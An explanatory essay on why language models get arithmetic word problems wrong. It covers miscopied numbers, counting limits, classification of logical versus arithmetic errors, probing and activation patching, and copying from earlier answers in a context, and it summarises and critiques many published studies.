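Suppose Nina starts with 52 red marbles and gives away 17, and a model answers that she has 25 left. It may have copied 52 as 42 and then subtracted correctly, or it may have copied both numbers correctly and made an error of ten when subtracting. The model used the numbers it was given only in the second case. Tests of a single stage can often distinguish such cases, but none of them rules out every other explanation.

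### Copying numbers out of the question

If a model writes out its working, a reader can compare the numbers in it with those in the question. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) did this for school word problems in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their tool, GSM-Ranges, takes 100 GSM8K questions in which every number has one or two digits and replaces the numbers at six levels of size. Level 1 keeps the original number of digits. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and the range grows tenfold at each further level, reaching 1 million to 10 million at level 6.

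The researchers read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of nine models at each of the top three levels. They found no copying errors at level 4, 2 in 900 responses at level 5, and 7 in 900 at level 6. Qwen 2.5 7B made four of those seven, but it got about a quarter of the level 6 questions wrong, so most of its failures had another cause. A sample of 100 can miss rare errors, since a model that miscopied a number in 3% of its responses would still have a one in twenty chance of showing none. Even so, miscopying is unlikely to cause many of the errors in ordinary word problems, where the numbers are far shorter.

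Long lists are much harder to copy. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open-weight models to write Python code containing every number in a list. Each number had 8 digits before the decimal point and 20 after it, and a script checked whether it appeared in the code exactly as given.

| Numbers in the list | Runs | Runs with every number present | Average share of numbers present |
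|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,200 | 41% | 63% |
| 300 | 2,200 | 0% | 16% |
| 500 | 2,200 | 0% | 7% |

The 41% is an average over very different models. With 100 numbers, GPT-OSS 120B reproduced the whole list in every run, and the small Llama 3.2 3B did so in 94.5% of runs. Six models never did, including one with 236 billion parameters.

Occasional slips can't explain the collapse at 300 numbers. If Llama 3.2 3B made independent errors at a constant rate, its success rate would fall from 94.5% with 100 numbers to about 84% (0.945³) with 300. Instead, it fell to zero. At 500 numbers, more than half of all runs contained none of the numbers, which looks more like abandoning the task than misreading digits. Haque and colleagues did not analyse the raw outputs, so they don't know how many responses hit a length limit, were refusals or contained something else. Their results show a problem with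 long outputs but provide little evidence about errors on a question with three numbers.

The same weakness appears in much stronger models when the text repeats itself. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. They also asked the models to rewrite sets of 200 to 500 measurements as Python lists. Accuracy fell as the input grew, often to well below 50%, although every input fitted easily into the model's context.

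To measure the effect of repetition, they took a block of 4 to 10 symbols, repeated it until the string was 1,000 symbols long, and then changed some symbols at random. The more blocks they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly.

Wen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways a model could copy. It could copy by position, looking up the 300th symbol when it has to write the 300th. Or it could copy by context, as an induction head does, finding an earlier place where the last few symbols occurred and writing whatever came next. Copying by context works well on ordinary prose, where few sequences recur. In 0101010101, the last few symbols match many places, so the model can lose track of its position. In a small model they trained, attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to draw on) showed signs of both methods.

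They also trained a model whose position scheme gives each token a row and a column, so that a symbol and its copy on the next line share a column. After training on copying, it copied strings of two symbols almost perfectly, even when they were longer than those it had trained on. Qwen3 8B, which uses the ordinary scheme, still failed after training on the same data. The comparison supports the explanation, although the two models differ in other ways.

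Copying by context would also fit the errors that Shrestha and colleagues quote from their word problems. In one, the model changed 1,337,042 to 13,337,042, and in others it changed 1333785 to 133785 or 13333785, each time adding or dropping a 3 in a run of 3s. A few examples prove little, but testers could avoid long numbers with repeated digits to keep copying errors out of an arithmetic test, or use only such numbers to provoke them.

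### Counting a list when only its length changes

The number in a question can also be implicit. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave models a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter occurred. They began with one letter and added one at a time, so the right answer rose by one with each question.

Their measure, counting capacity, is the length up to which a model usually gives the exact count. They find it by choosing the length that best divides a model's results into a stretch with accuracy above one half and a stretch with accuracy below it. Isolated errors before that length don't lower the model's capacity. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Gemini 3.7 Flash 352 and Claude Sonnet 5 only 89. Repeat tests of the same model could differ by 20 to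 30%, so small gaps between models aren't meaningful.

Accuracy typically drops from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the capacity. Many of the wrong answers still preserve part of the right one. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, as 337 would be for 437. It made the same mistake when it had to write the answer in words or as separate digits, so it wasn't losing the hundred while writing out the final number. These answers count as wrong, but they track the length of the list closely.

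In one of two control tasks that help narrow down the cause, Dai and Fan asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to copy the sequence without counting it. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 letters exactly, five times as many as it could count, so an inability to reproduce the sequence doesn't explain its failure to count 89. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420, not far beyond its counting limit, and left out blocks of 50 to 200 letters from longer sequences, so its copying and counting errors could still have a common cause.

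In the other control, the prompt gave a starting value and a series of written additions and subtractions. Claude Sonnet 5 applied 320 of these essentially without error, so it can keep a running total over many steps. Identical letters lack the distinct places that written steps have in the text, so a model that writes "that makes 60 so far" has no way to find the sixtieth letter again. This would explain why reasoning helped so little. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens.

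A counting failure isn't evidence that a model misreads numbers in a word problem. Claude Sonnet 5 loses count at around 89 letters, but the numeral 89 is only one or two tokens, which it has seen many times.

### Telling a wrong set-up from bad arithmetic

When a model has copied its numbers correctly and still gets the wrong answer, the next step is to redo its arithmetic. If correcting it gives the right answer, the model set up the problem properly. Doing this by hand for thousands of responses would take too long, so two groups of researchers automated it.

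To classify errors on GSM-Ranges, GPT-4o translates each wrong solution into a short Python program that follows the same steps. If the program gives the right answer, the error is "non-logical", which means bad arithmetic or a miscopied number. Otherwise the error is "logical". GPT-4o also receives a list of the numbers in the question so that it can correct any the tested model miscopied. It doesn't see the question itself, because Shrestha and colleagues found that it tended to repair faulty reasoning when it did. They checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

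GSM-ALT uses algebra instead. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) had a mathematical language model rewrite each solution with letters in place of the numbers, and compared the resulting formula with the template's. If the two match, the tested model made only calculation errors; otherwise, it made a reasoning error. The rewriting succeeded about 90% of the time in a preliminary check.

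Applied to the marble question, with 52 red marbles, 38 blue ones and 17 given away, the two methods would sort errors like this:

| Model's working | What went wrong | GSM-Ranges | GSM-ALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 = 45 | Calculation | Non-logical | Calculation |
| 25 − 17 = 8 | Copying | Non-logical | Depends on which letter replaces 25 |
| 38 − 17 = 21 | Binding | Logical | Reasoning |
| 52 + 17 = 69 | Operation | Logical | Reasoning |

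Neither method distinguishes attaching a number to the wrong thing from choosing the wrong operation, although the first error is much closer to misreading. To tell them apart, a tester has to look at the model's working or choose numbers so that the likely errors give different answers.

Each level of GSM-Ranges has 5,000 questions, 50 from each template. The table shows the percentage of all responses with each kind of error for some of the models. A response with both kinds counts only as a logical error, so the table understates the share with bad arithmetic. The figures for o3-mini come from only 100 questions per level.

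| Model | Logical, level 1 | Logical, level 6 | Non-logical, level 1 | Non-logical, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Larger numbers mostly produced more arithmetic errors. This matters for judging whether models use the numbers in a question, because a response with the right method and wrong arithmetic has plainly used them. By early 2025, o3-mini made almost no such errors on problems of this kind. It wrote longer responses as the numbers grew, from an average of 288 tokens at level 1 to 580 at level 6.

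The rise in logical errors is harder to explain, since the method needed is the same at every level. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the models had lost the ability to find it. They drew up to 48 responses to each question at a higher temperature and counted how many questions had the right set-up in at least one of them, which is like pass@k with the arithmetic corrected. With one response, Gemma 2 2B set up 74 of 100 questions correctly at level 1 and 59 at level 6. With 48 responses, the figures were 92 and 94. Large numbers made the right method less likely but didn't put it out of reach. (With 48 attempts, a model will also hit on some correct set-ups by luck.)

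Some of these logical errors may also begin as arithmetic errors. A model might multiply 3,124,213 by 25 in parts and leave one out. The Python program would then omit the same part, and the method would record a logical error even though the model had set up the problem correctly. An arithmetic error can also cause errors later in a solution, as when Llama 3 8B calculated a negative number of artists in the conference problem and concluded that the question was faulty.

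Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with smaller numbers. They made templates from 250 GSM8K training questions and generated 1,000 instances of each with numbers from 1 to 99 and another 1,000 with numbers from 1 to 9,999. Averaged over six models, the percentages of all responses with each kind of error were:

| Questions | Calculation errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3.3 | 9.9 |
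| New numbers, 1 to 99 | 17.9 | 14.1 |
| New numbers, 1 to 9,999 | 44.8 | 19.2 |

Three-quarters of the errors on the original questions were in the reasoning, but with the largest numbers nearly three-quarters were in the calculation. A shift this large is almost certainly real. The rise in reasoning errors from 14.1% to 19.2% is less certain, because one rewriting in ten failed. If all of those failures made calculation errors look like reasoning errors, the corrected figures would be about 12% and 14%, and most of the rise would disappear. Some reasoning errors could also have been counted as calculation errors, because the model that did the rewriting could see the question, as GPT-4o could when it repaired faulty reasoning in the other study.

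Another approach is to test each skill separately, as Cheng and colleagues did with the expression for Weng's pay and its value. These tests have the same limitation as the control questions for the Alice puzzle, because a model may have a skill and still not use it on a particular attempt.

Shrestha and colleagues tried to close that gap by giving models each sum they had got wrong in a word problem, this time on its own. At level 2, Llama 3.2 3B failed again on only 127 of 1,480 sums, and GPT-4o on 20 of 40. They conclude that models calculate less well when the sum is part of a story. This goes too far, because they retested only failures. Any change in the prompt will fix some of those errors, and it may also cause errors on sums that the model originally got right, so a fair comparison would retest those sums too.

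All of these methods except the separate tests rely on the model's written working, which may not be how it reached its answer. Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 the final number couldn't be derived from the visible reasoning. In some traces, the model gave an answer before counting anything and then "checked" it. The mismatch is probably smaller for word problems, because their distinct steps are easier to write down, but a slip in the working doesn't prove where the answer came from.

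### Long numbers, unfamiliar numbers and tokens

Longer numbers need more steps, take up more tokens, and are rarer in training text, so any of these could explain why arithmetic gets worse with larger numbers.

The GSM-Ranges results give some idea of the role of tokens. The table shows non-logical errors, in percent, for three models.

| Level | Size of numbers | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen 2.5 7B |
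|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As in the original | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 25.1 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 49.5 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 59.1 | 18.1 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 100,000 to 1 million | 61.8 | 35.0 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 1 million to 10 million | 68.8 | 38.6 | 16.4 |

These results don't establish whether token boundaries cause the errors. Llama 3 models encode a three-digit number as one token, and Llama 3.2 3B's error rate doubled at level 3, where numbers first need two tokens. Qwen 2.5 encodes every digit separately, and its errors rose much more evenly. Both patterns fit the idea that token boundaries cause errors, but GPT-3.5's largest jump came between levels 4 and 5. If its tokenizer groups digits in threes, as GPT-style tokenizers do, numbers at both levels take two tokens, so an extra token wouldn't explain that jump. The models also differ in size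 and training, which could account for the differences in their errors.

In the counting test, Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, the number of tokens per item accounted for only about 1% of the variation within each model, so the appearance of the text mattered in some way that token counts don't capture.

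An older explanation for these errors is that some numbers appear less often in training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), studied models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text in which they could count how often each number appeared. The models were much more accurate on arithmetic with common numbers. In some tests, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth.

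That result made it risky to infer general arithmetic skill from success on familiar numbers. It may also help explain why models do worse on some instances of a template than on others. But common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to calculate with, so the correlation doesn't establish that frequency is the cause. The models tested were also far weaker than today's.

Shrestha and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar numbers also explain the models' logical errors. In GSM8K, 94.9% of the numbers are below 1,000, and in the MATH competition problems 98.0% are. Logical errors generally rose more between levels 1 and 3 than between levels 3 and 6, which would make sense if all numbers above a few thousand were about equally unfamiliar to a model. The training data of most of these models isn't public, so this explanation remains a guess.

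A tester could separate frequency from difficulty by comparing sums such as 1984 + 13 and 7984 + 13. Both need the same steps and have the same number of digits, but 1984 is far more common in ordinary text than 7984. A difference in accuracy over many such pairs would be much better evidence that familiarity affects accuracy than comparing 7 with 7,000,000.

### What a probe can find

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the error inside the model. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers at each token, called its internal state, and updates that list layer by layer. A probe that recovers a count from this state can be as simple as a weighted sum:

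estimated count = w · h + b

Here h is the internal state. The researcher trains the probe by choosing the weights w and the constant b that best fit examples where the count is known, then tests it on examples not used in training.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on a model's internal state as it added three-digit numbers. The probes could recover both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. A wrong sum therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the information needed for the right one. A related probe predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the model's answer would be right.

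A probe shows only that someone could work out the answer from the model's internal state, which is not enough to say that the model "knew" it. If the state contains 52 and 17 in a convenient form, a probe might learn to calculate 35 from them even though no later part of the model does so.

The counting study has a clear example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Dai and Fan trained probes to estimate the count from the layers of six open-weight models. In the early layers, the estimate rounded to the exact count 69% to 96% of the time across the models. When the list was too long for the model to count, the early-layer estimate still rose as the list grew, though less steeply than for shorter lists. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose.

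They then used the probe to edit the state. The probe's weights define a direction, and moving the state along it raises the count the probe predicts. They made this edit at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, and the answer stayed the same in nearly every case. The edit was somewhat like pushing a car's speedometer needle, which shows the speed accurately but doesn't control it.

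A value that a probe can read may sometimes affect the model's answer. When Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed a model's state towards a probe's reading in their word-pair experiment, accuracy rose. Only an intervention can show whether the value affects the answer, because the probe can read it equally well either way.

### Replacing one input's activity with another's

Patching is an intervention that doesn't need a probe. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies part of its internal activity from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer changes to match the first prompt, the copied activity carried information that the rest of the model uses.

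Cheng and colleagues used patching to find where a model chooses an operation and where it calculates. They wrote pairs of problems with the same numbers, in which someone buys things in one (5 + 3 = 8) and eats them in the other (5 − 3 = 2). Then they copied the activity of one layer at a time from the addition into the subtraction. They measured the effect by comparing the model's preference for 8 over 2 in three runs:

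effect = (patched − subtraction) / (addition − subtraction)

The preference is the difference between the scores the model assigns to the two answers. If it is +6 in the addition, −4 in the subtraction and +3.5 after patching, the patch recovers 7.5 of the 10 points between the addition and the subtraction, so the effect is 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the preference, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for 8.

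In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the choice of operation reached the last token around layers 13 and 14. The numbers arrived at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this order by copying activity from a problem with 5 + 3 into one with 11 − 7:

- At layer 14, the patch made 18 more likely. The model had received the plus but still had its own 11 and 7.
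- From layer 15, the patch increasingly favoured 8, because it now brought the 5 and the 3 as well.
- By layer 18, it brought the finished result, 8.

The operation could even come from a problem with no numbers in it. Copying activity from a problem whose answer was x − y into one that needed 5 + 3 shifted the model towards answering 2. This is strong evidence that the model represents the set-up separately from the numbers, at least in one- or two-step problems that it answers without writing any working.

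Patching can also show that a model uses less of a representation than a probe or a plot would suggest. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen 2.5 7B as it named the larger of two numbers. Plots of the model's internal states show number values lying along a curve, and other researchers have found that models use such curves when adding. But the curve mattered little in this task, since replacing only the part of the state that lay along one straight direction was enough to change the model's answer.

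In the paper's example, the first run compares 60 with 10 and the second compares 3 with 10. After the patch, the model answers the second prompt with 3. The patch carried over the result that the first number was larger, but not the number 60, and the model then read the first number in the second prompt. It read that number correctly but chose the wrong one of the two.

Patching worked in the counting test, although editing the probe's direction had not. Dai and Fan replaced the states of the last 8 to 12 letters with states from a list of a different length, then let the model process further letters. The final answer continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases for GPT-OSS 20B, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for GPT-OSS 120B. Dummy patches had no effect, as expected. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, an earlier version of the study, reports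 that in Gemma 3 27B, replacing the letters' states changed the answer most in the middle layers, while replacing only the last token's state worked only in late layers. The count seems to build up across the letters and move to the end of the prompt shortly before the model answers.

### How models add, and why near misses look as they do

Switching off parts of a model can show which ones it needs. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that Llama 2 uses for simple sums. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. They compared sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions in which a meaningless word replaced "plus". Fewer than 5% of the heads made much difference, and those attended mainly to the numbers and the operation.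 When they replaced the activity of the important components with an average, accuracy fell by about 70%.

Zhang and colleagues used only sums that the models had got right, so their work explains how a correct answer comes about but doesn't show which part is at fault when a model gets a sum wrong. It does suggest checking these heads, because if they missed one of the numbers, the later layers would lack the correct input.

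Other studies describe the calculation itself. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than the method children learn at school. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range, and each makes a set of matching answers more likely. The model usually gets the right answer because many of these small effects add up in its favour. On this account, a model can read two similar sums correctly and still get one wrong, because a different mix of heuristics applies to each.

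Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the rough size of the result and another that worked out the last digit from 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which the researchers had not observed inside it.

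Separate paths for size and last digit would explain some common near misses. When a model gives 45 for 52 − 17, the last digit is right and the tens digit is wrong. The counts that were exactly 100 too low also had the right last digit and a wrong higher digit. Neither example proves that separate paths caused the error, since a pupil who borrows a ten and forgets to reduce the 5 also gets 45. But the model's explanation of its own sum is another reason not to assume that written working describes the calculation.

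### What patching leaves open

Patching is better evidence than a probe because it tests what the rest of the model does with the information. But Hindupur and colleagues point out that most of their experiments show that a direction is enough to change the answer, not that the model needs it. The model might reach the same answer without that direction. They also found some of their directions by searching for whatever changes the output as predicted, and such a search can pick up shortcuts that the model doesn't normally use.

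When a patch copies a whole internal state, its success shows that something in the state matters but doesn't identify what, because the state may contain the number, the operation, the likely answer and much else. The best protection against this ambiguity is to compare prompts that differ in only one respect, as in the buying and eating problems.

A patching test of the Alice puzzle could directly check whether a wrong answer depends on the number in the question. Suppose an open-weight model answers 4 when Alice has 4 sisters and 6 when she has 6, leaving Alice out both times. The tester copies the early-layer activity at the number of sisters from the prompt with 6 into the prompt with 4. If the answer changes from 4 to 6, the model was using the number in the prompt, and leaving Alice out was a later error. If the answer stays at 4, the test is less conclusive, because the model may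 have picked up the number at another token or in a different layer. Outsiders can't run this test on GPT-4, which had some of the sharpest swings on the original puzzle, because OpenAI hasn't released its weights.

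## Repeating the template within one conversation

Most of the tests described so far put each question in a fresh conversation, but people trying out a chatbot by hand often type the next version below the last one. Suppose someone asks about Nina with 9 red marbles, 4 blue ones and 3 given away, gets the answer 6, and then asks about 52, 38 and 17 in the same conversation. The context now contains both sets of numbers and the first answer. If the model replies 6 again, it may have copied that answer. Unlike an answer recalled from training, the copied number is in the conversation, where a tester can remove or change it.

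Earlier instances can also help, as eight solved versions of the same question did for some weaker models on GSM-NoOp.

### How attention continues a pattern

The induction heads mentioned in the first section continue a repeated pattern in three steps. Leaving aside the markers between turns, the marble conversation would go like this:

1. In an early layer, one attention head passes information about each token to the token after it. The internal state at the first answer, 6, then includes the fact that the words "have left?" came just before.
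2. When the model reaches "have left?" again, an induction head in a later layer searches for earlier tokens that followed the same words. It finds the 6.
3. The induction head copies the 6 forward, which makes 6 more likely as the next token.

To identify these heads, *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) gave models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, so that only the repetition made the next token predictable.

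A repeated template causes the same difficulty as the repetitive strings that Wen and colleagues asked models to copy. After ten marble questions, "have left?" in the eleventh matches ten earlier places equally well, and the answers that follow those places may all be wrong for the eleventh. "Nina has" also comes before eleven different numbers, and only the last is current, so the model has to use position as well as wording to find it.

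*Unable to Forget* (2025) tested a related problem by giving models a stream of labels whose values kept changing, then asking for the current value of each. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), which summarises that work, the wrong answers were systematically outdated values, and telling models to ignore the earlier values helped only a little. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier values interfered with recall of later ones more than later values interfered with recall of earlier ones, in all 39 models it tested. The models gave more than 97% of their wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty.

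A repeated template resembles such a stream, with "Nina's red marbles" as one of the labels. The template should be easier, though, because each new question restates all the numbers just before the model answers.

### Repetitive Algebra

Repetitive Algebra, a task that Tom Tseng submitted to a public contest, sets the pull of earlier answers against simple algebra. The contest sought tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the winners. Each of the 1,000 prompts in Tseng's task contains ten solved equations and then one to solve. In the published example, the first nine answers are all 39:

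| Equation | Answer given in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 73 = a + 34 | 39 |
| −38 = a + −77 | 39 |
| Seven more equations in a | 39 each time |
| 5 = c + −30 | 35 |
| −11 = c + −50 | None; the model has to answer |

The right answer is 39. A model can reach it by solving the equation or by copying the most common answer, while a model that copies the most recent answer gives 35. The scoring only compares the probabilities the model assigns to these two numbers.

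McKenzie and colleagues measured size mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The direction of the results depended on the family of models:

| Models | Accuracy as size increased |
|---|---|
| PaLM | Rose |
| OPT, and GPT-3 models trained further on highly rated outputs | Mostly rose, or fell and then rose |
| Original GPT-3, Gopher, and Anthropic's research models | Fell |
| GPT-4 (one size) | Nearly perfect |

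McKenzie and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy to a surprisingly strong preference for recent text. If small models copy the most common answer and larger models copy the most recent one, accuracy falls with size even though neither group is solving the questions.

Accuracy therefore can't show whether a model copied the answer or solved the problem. GPT-4 could surely do this subtraction, so its score probably reflects algebra, but it would have scored just as well by copying 39. The scoring also hides arithmetic errors. A model that would have added −11 and −50 to get −61 still gets credit if it assigns 39 a higher probability than 35.

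The published example has two further weaknesses. The ninth equation, −11 = a + −50, is the final question with a different letter, so a model could copy that equation's answer. Also, the only solved equation that uses c has the answer 35, so a model that answers 35 may be matching the letter, as an induction head could, rather than favouring recent text.

Changing the last equation to −14 = c + −56 would fix most of this. The right answer would then be 42, which appears nowhere in the prompt. If the model could write any number, its answer would show whether it had copied 39, copied 35, or added −14 and −56 to get −70.

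Another winning task, Pattern Match Suppression, tests whether models can break a pattern when instructed to, without any arithmetic. The model is given A, B, A, B, A and must complete a series of six symbols that alternates between A and B but ends unexpectedly. The sixth should be another A. All the models did poorly, and among the larger ones only GPT-4 and the further-trained GPT-3 models ever got it right.

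### When copying gives a different answer

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used invented words so that copying an example would give a different answer from following the question. In one prompt, "small" adds the ending -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt also gives three combinations, including "big one zud", which becomes zud-or-um. The model must then give the form for "big many wug". The right answer is wug-or-nak, but a model that copies the last ending from the closest example writes wug-or-um.

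The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 models assigned to these two answers. Six gave the copied answer a much higher probability, eight gave the right one a much higher probability, and three fell in between. Model size alone didn't determine the result, since Pythia 12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B did not.

Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time to find out which text controlled the answer. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the ending in the closest example had about twice as much effect as blocking "many" in the question. In the models that favored the right answer, blocking "many" had several times as much effect as blocking the ending.

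The models that copied had still read the question. When the researchers patched in the internal state for a different requested value, these models switched to the matching combination if the prompt had already shown it, but rarely if they had to construct it. In a separate experiment, a training penalty made a small model's main copying heads almost stop attending to the ending they tended to copy, but the model still never wrote the right form. A copied answer is therefore weak evidence of misreading, because the model may have read the question but been unable to construct the answer.

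### Copying the last number in the working

A model can also copy from its own earlier working. Liu gave small models complete GSM8K solutions, some of them altered, and had the models write only the final answer. In one case, Liu added "Therefore, the answer is 45" to a solution that had correctly reached 72, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 45.

Over hundreds of problems, Qwen and Llama 3.2 1B gave the inserted number 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma 2 2B gave it only 12% to 19% of the time on the problems where it could reliably finish an unaltered solution.

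The wording around the number made a large difference. The table shows how often the first two models copied it:

| Added text | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence giving the number as the answer | 89% | 88% |
| "actually it should be" and the number | 77% | 85% |
| The number alone | 45% | 26% |
| "Note:" and the number | 21% | 34% |

A model asked for the final answer in this test may reasonably repeat 45, because the text has just given that as the answer. Copying 45 is weak evidence of whether the model read the problem.

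When Liu kept the correct intermediate steps but replaced the final result with a wrong number, Qwen was right only 8% of the time, compared with 40% when the solution stopped before the result. The wrong number apparently kept Qwen from finishing calculations it could otherwise finish.

When the models wrote their own solutions, the final answer in 90% to 96% of wrong responses matched the last number in the working. Liu takes this as further evidence of copying, but a model that miscalculates a total, writes it down and then reports it would produce the same match.

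The two larger models that Liu tested copied wrong numbers much less often. Qwen 2.5 7B copied them about 10% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B between 5% and 32%, depending on how the wrong number was chosen.

### Wrong answers that stay in the conversation

Telling a model that its answer is wrong leaves the answer in the context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect on agents (models that call software tools), using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model's context contained a failed call followed by its error message. Among four possible next calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

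To test whether the models had misunderstood the error messages, Gumaan replaced them with a neutral acknowledgement. The presence of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, while telling the models not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats more common, because with greedy sampling the same context produces the same call.

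The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, and nearly all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. These results are weak evidence of how a leading chatbot would respond to a correction.

Larger models do copy heavily from long prompts. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems whose relevant numbers were scattered among many irrelevant ones. When prompts were about 8,000 tokens long, 20% of the three-token sequences in Claude Opus 4.5's working also appeared in the prompt. At 64,000 tokens, the share was 30%. For Qwen 3.5 Plus, it rose from 42% to 71%.

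At the longest length, DeepSeek V3.2 copied much more in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This could mean that copying causes errors, or that the model copies more of the prompt once it has already gone wrong. The right answers also took more of their copied text from the relevant passages. Training that rewarded copying from those passages and penalised copying from the rest raised average scores by up to 4.6 points over ordinary training, which suggests that copying the wrong material causes some of the errors.

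An older explanation is that models resort to repetition when they are uncertain. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for lists longer than the facts allowed, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. Smaller models tended to repeat items, while larger ones invented more.

### Multi-turn arithmetic and batches of questions

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on arithmetic over many turns. The model received a list of words, each with a number. In each turn it looked up a word and added its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated the total correctly, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically count again.

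When all the earlier answers in the conversation were correct, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier turns reduced the drop in accuracy.

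A running total requires the model to use its last answer, whereas a new marble question doesn't. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) included both kinds of task in one conversation. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to add two new numbers, copy a random token and write how many records it had seen. It also had to spot records whose code had appeared before.

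The model got the new sum or the code wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. This error rate did not clearly increase during the conversation, although a modest rise is possible. The model made no mistakes in the count until Serval raised one of its earlier counts by 10. It then continued from the false number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before each message corrected the error within two steps.

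The task asked for the count to continue from the previous one, so the model was partly following instructions when it continued from the false number. The contrast with the sums is still informative, because hundreds of earlier sums had little visible effect on new ones, even in a fairly small model. But the model got worse at comparing the current record with earlier ones. It wrongly reported a new code as a repeat once in the first 200 steps of the 20 runs and 39 times in the last 200.

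Another way to share a context is to put several questions in one prompt. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models this way, with 3 to 12 problems per prompt from GSM8K or 2 to 5 from AIME 2024. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models.

| Model | GSM8K, one at a time | GSM8K, in batches | AIME, one at a time | AIME, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 81.7 | 52.5 |
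| o4-mini | 93.7 | 93.1 | 73.3 | 49.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 89.8 | 61.1 | 55.8 | 24.4 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-1.5B | 84.6 | 70.2 | 29.2 | 5.0 |

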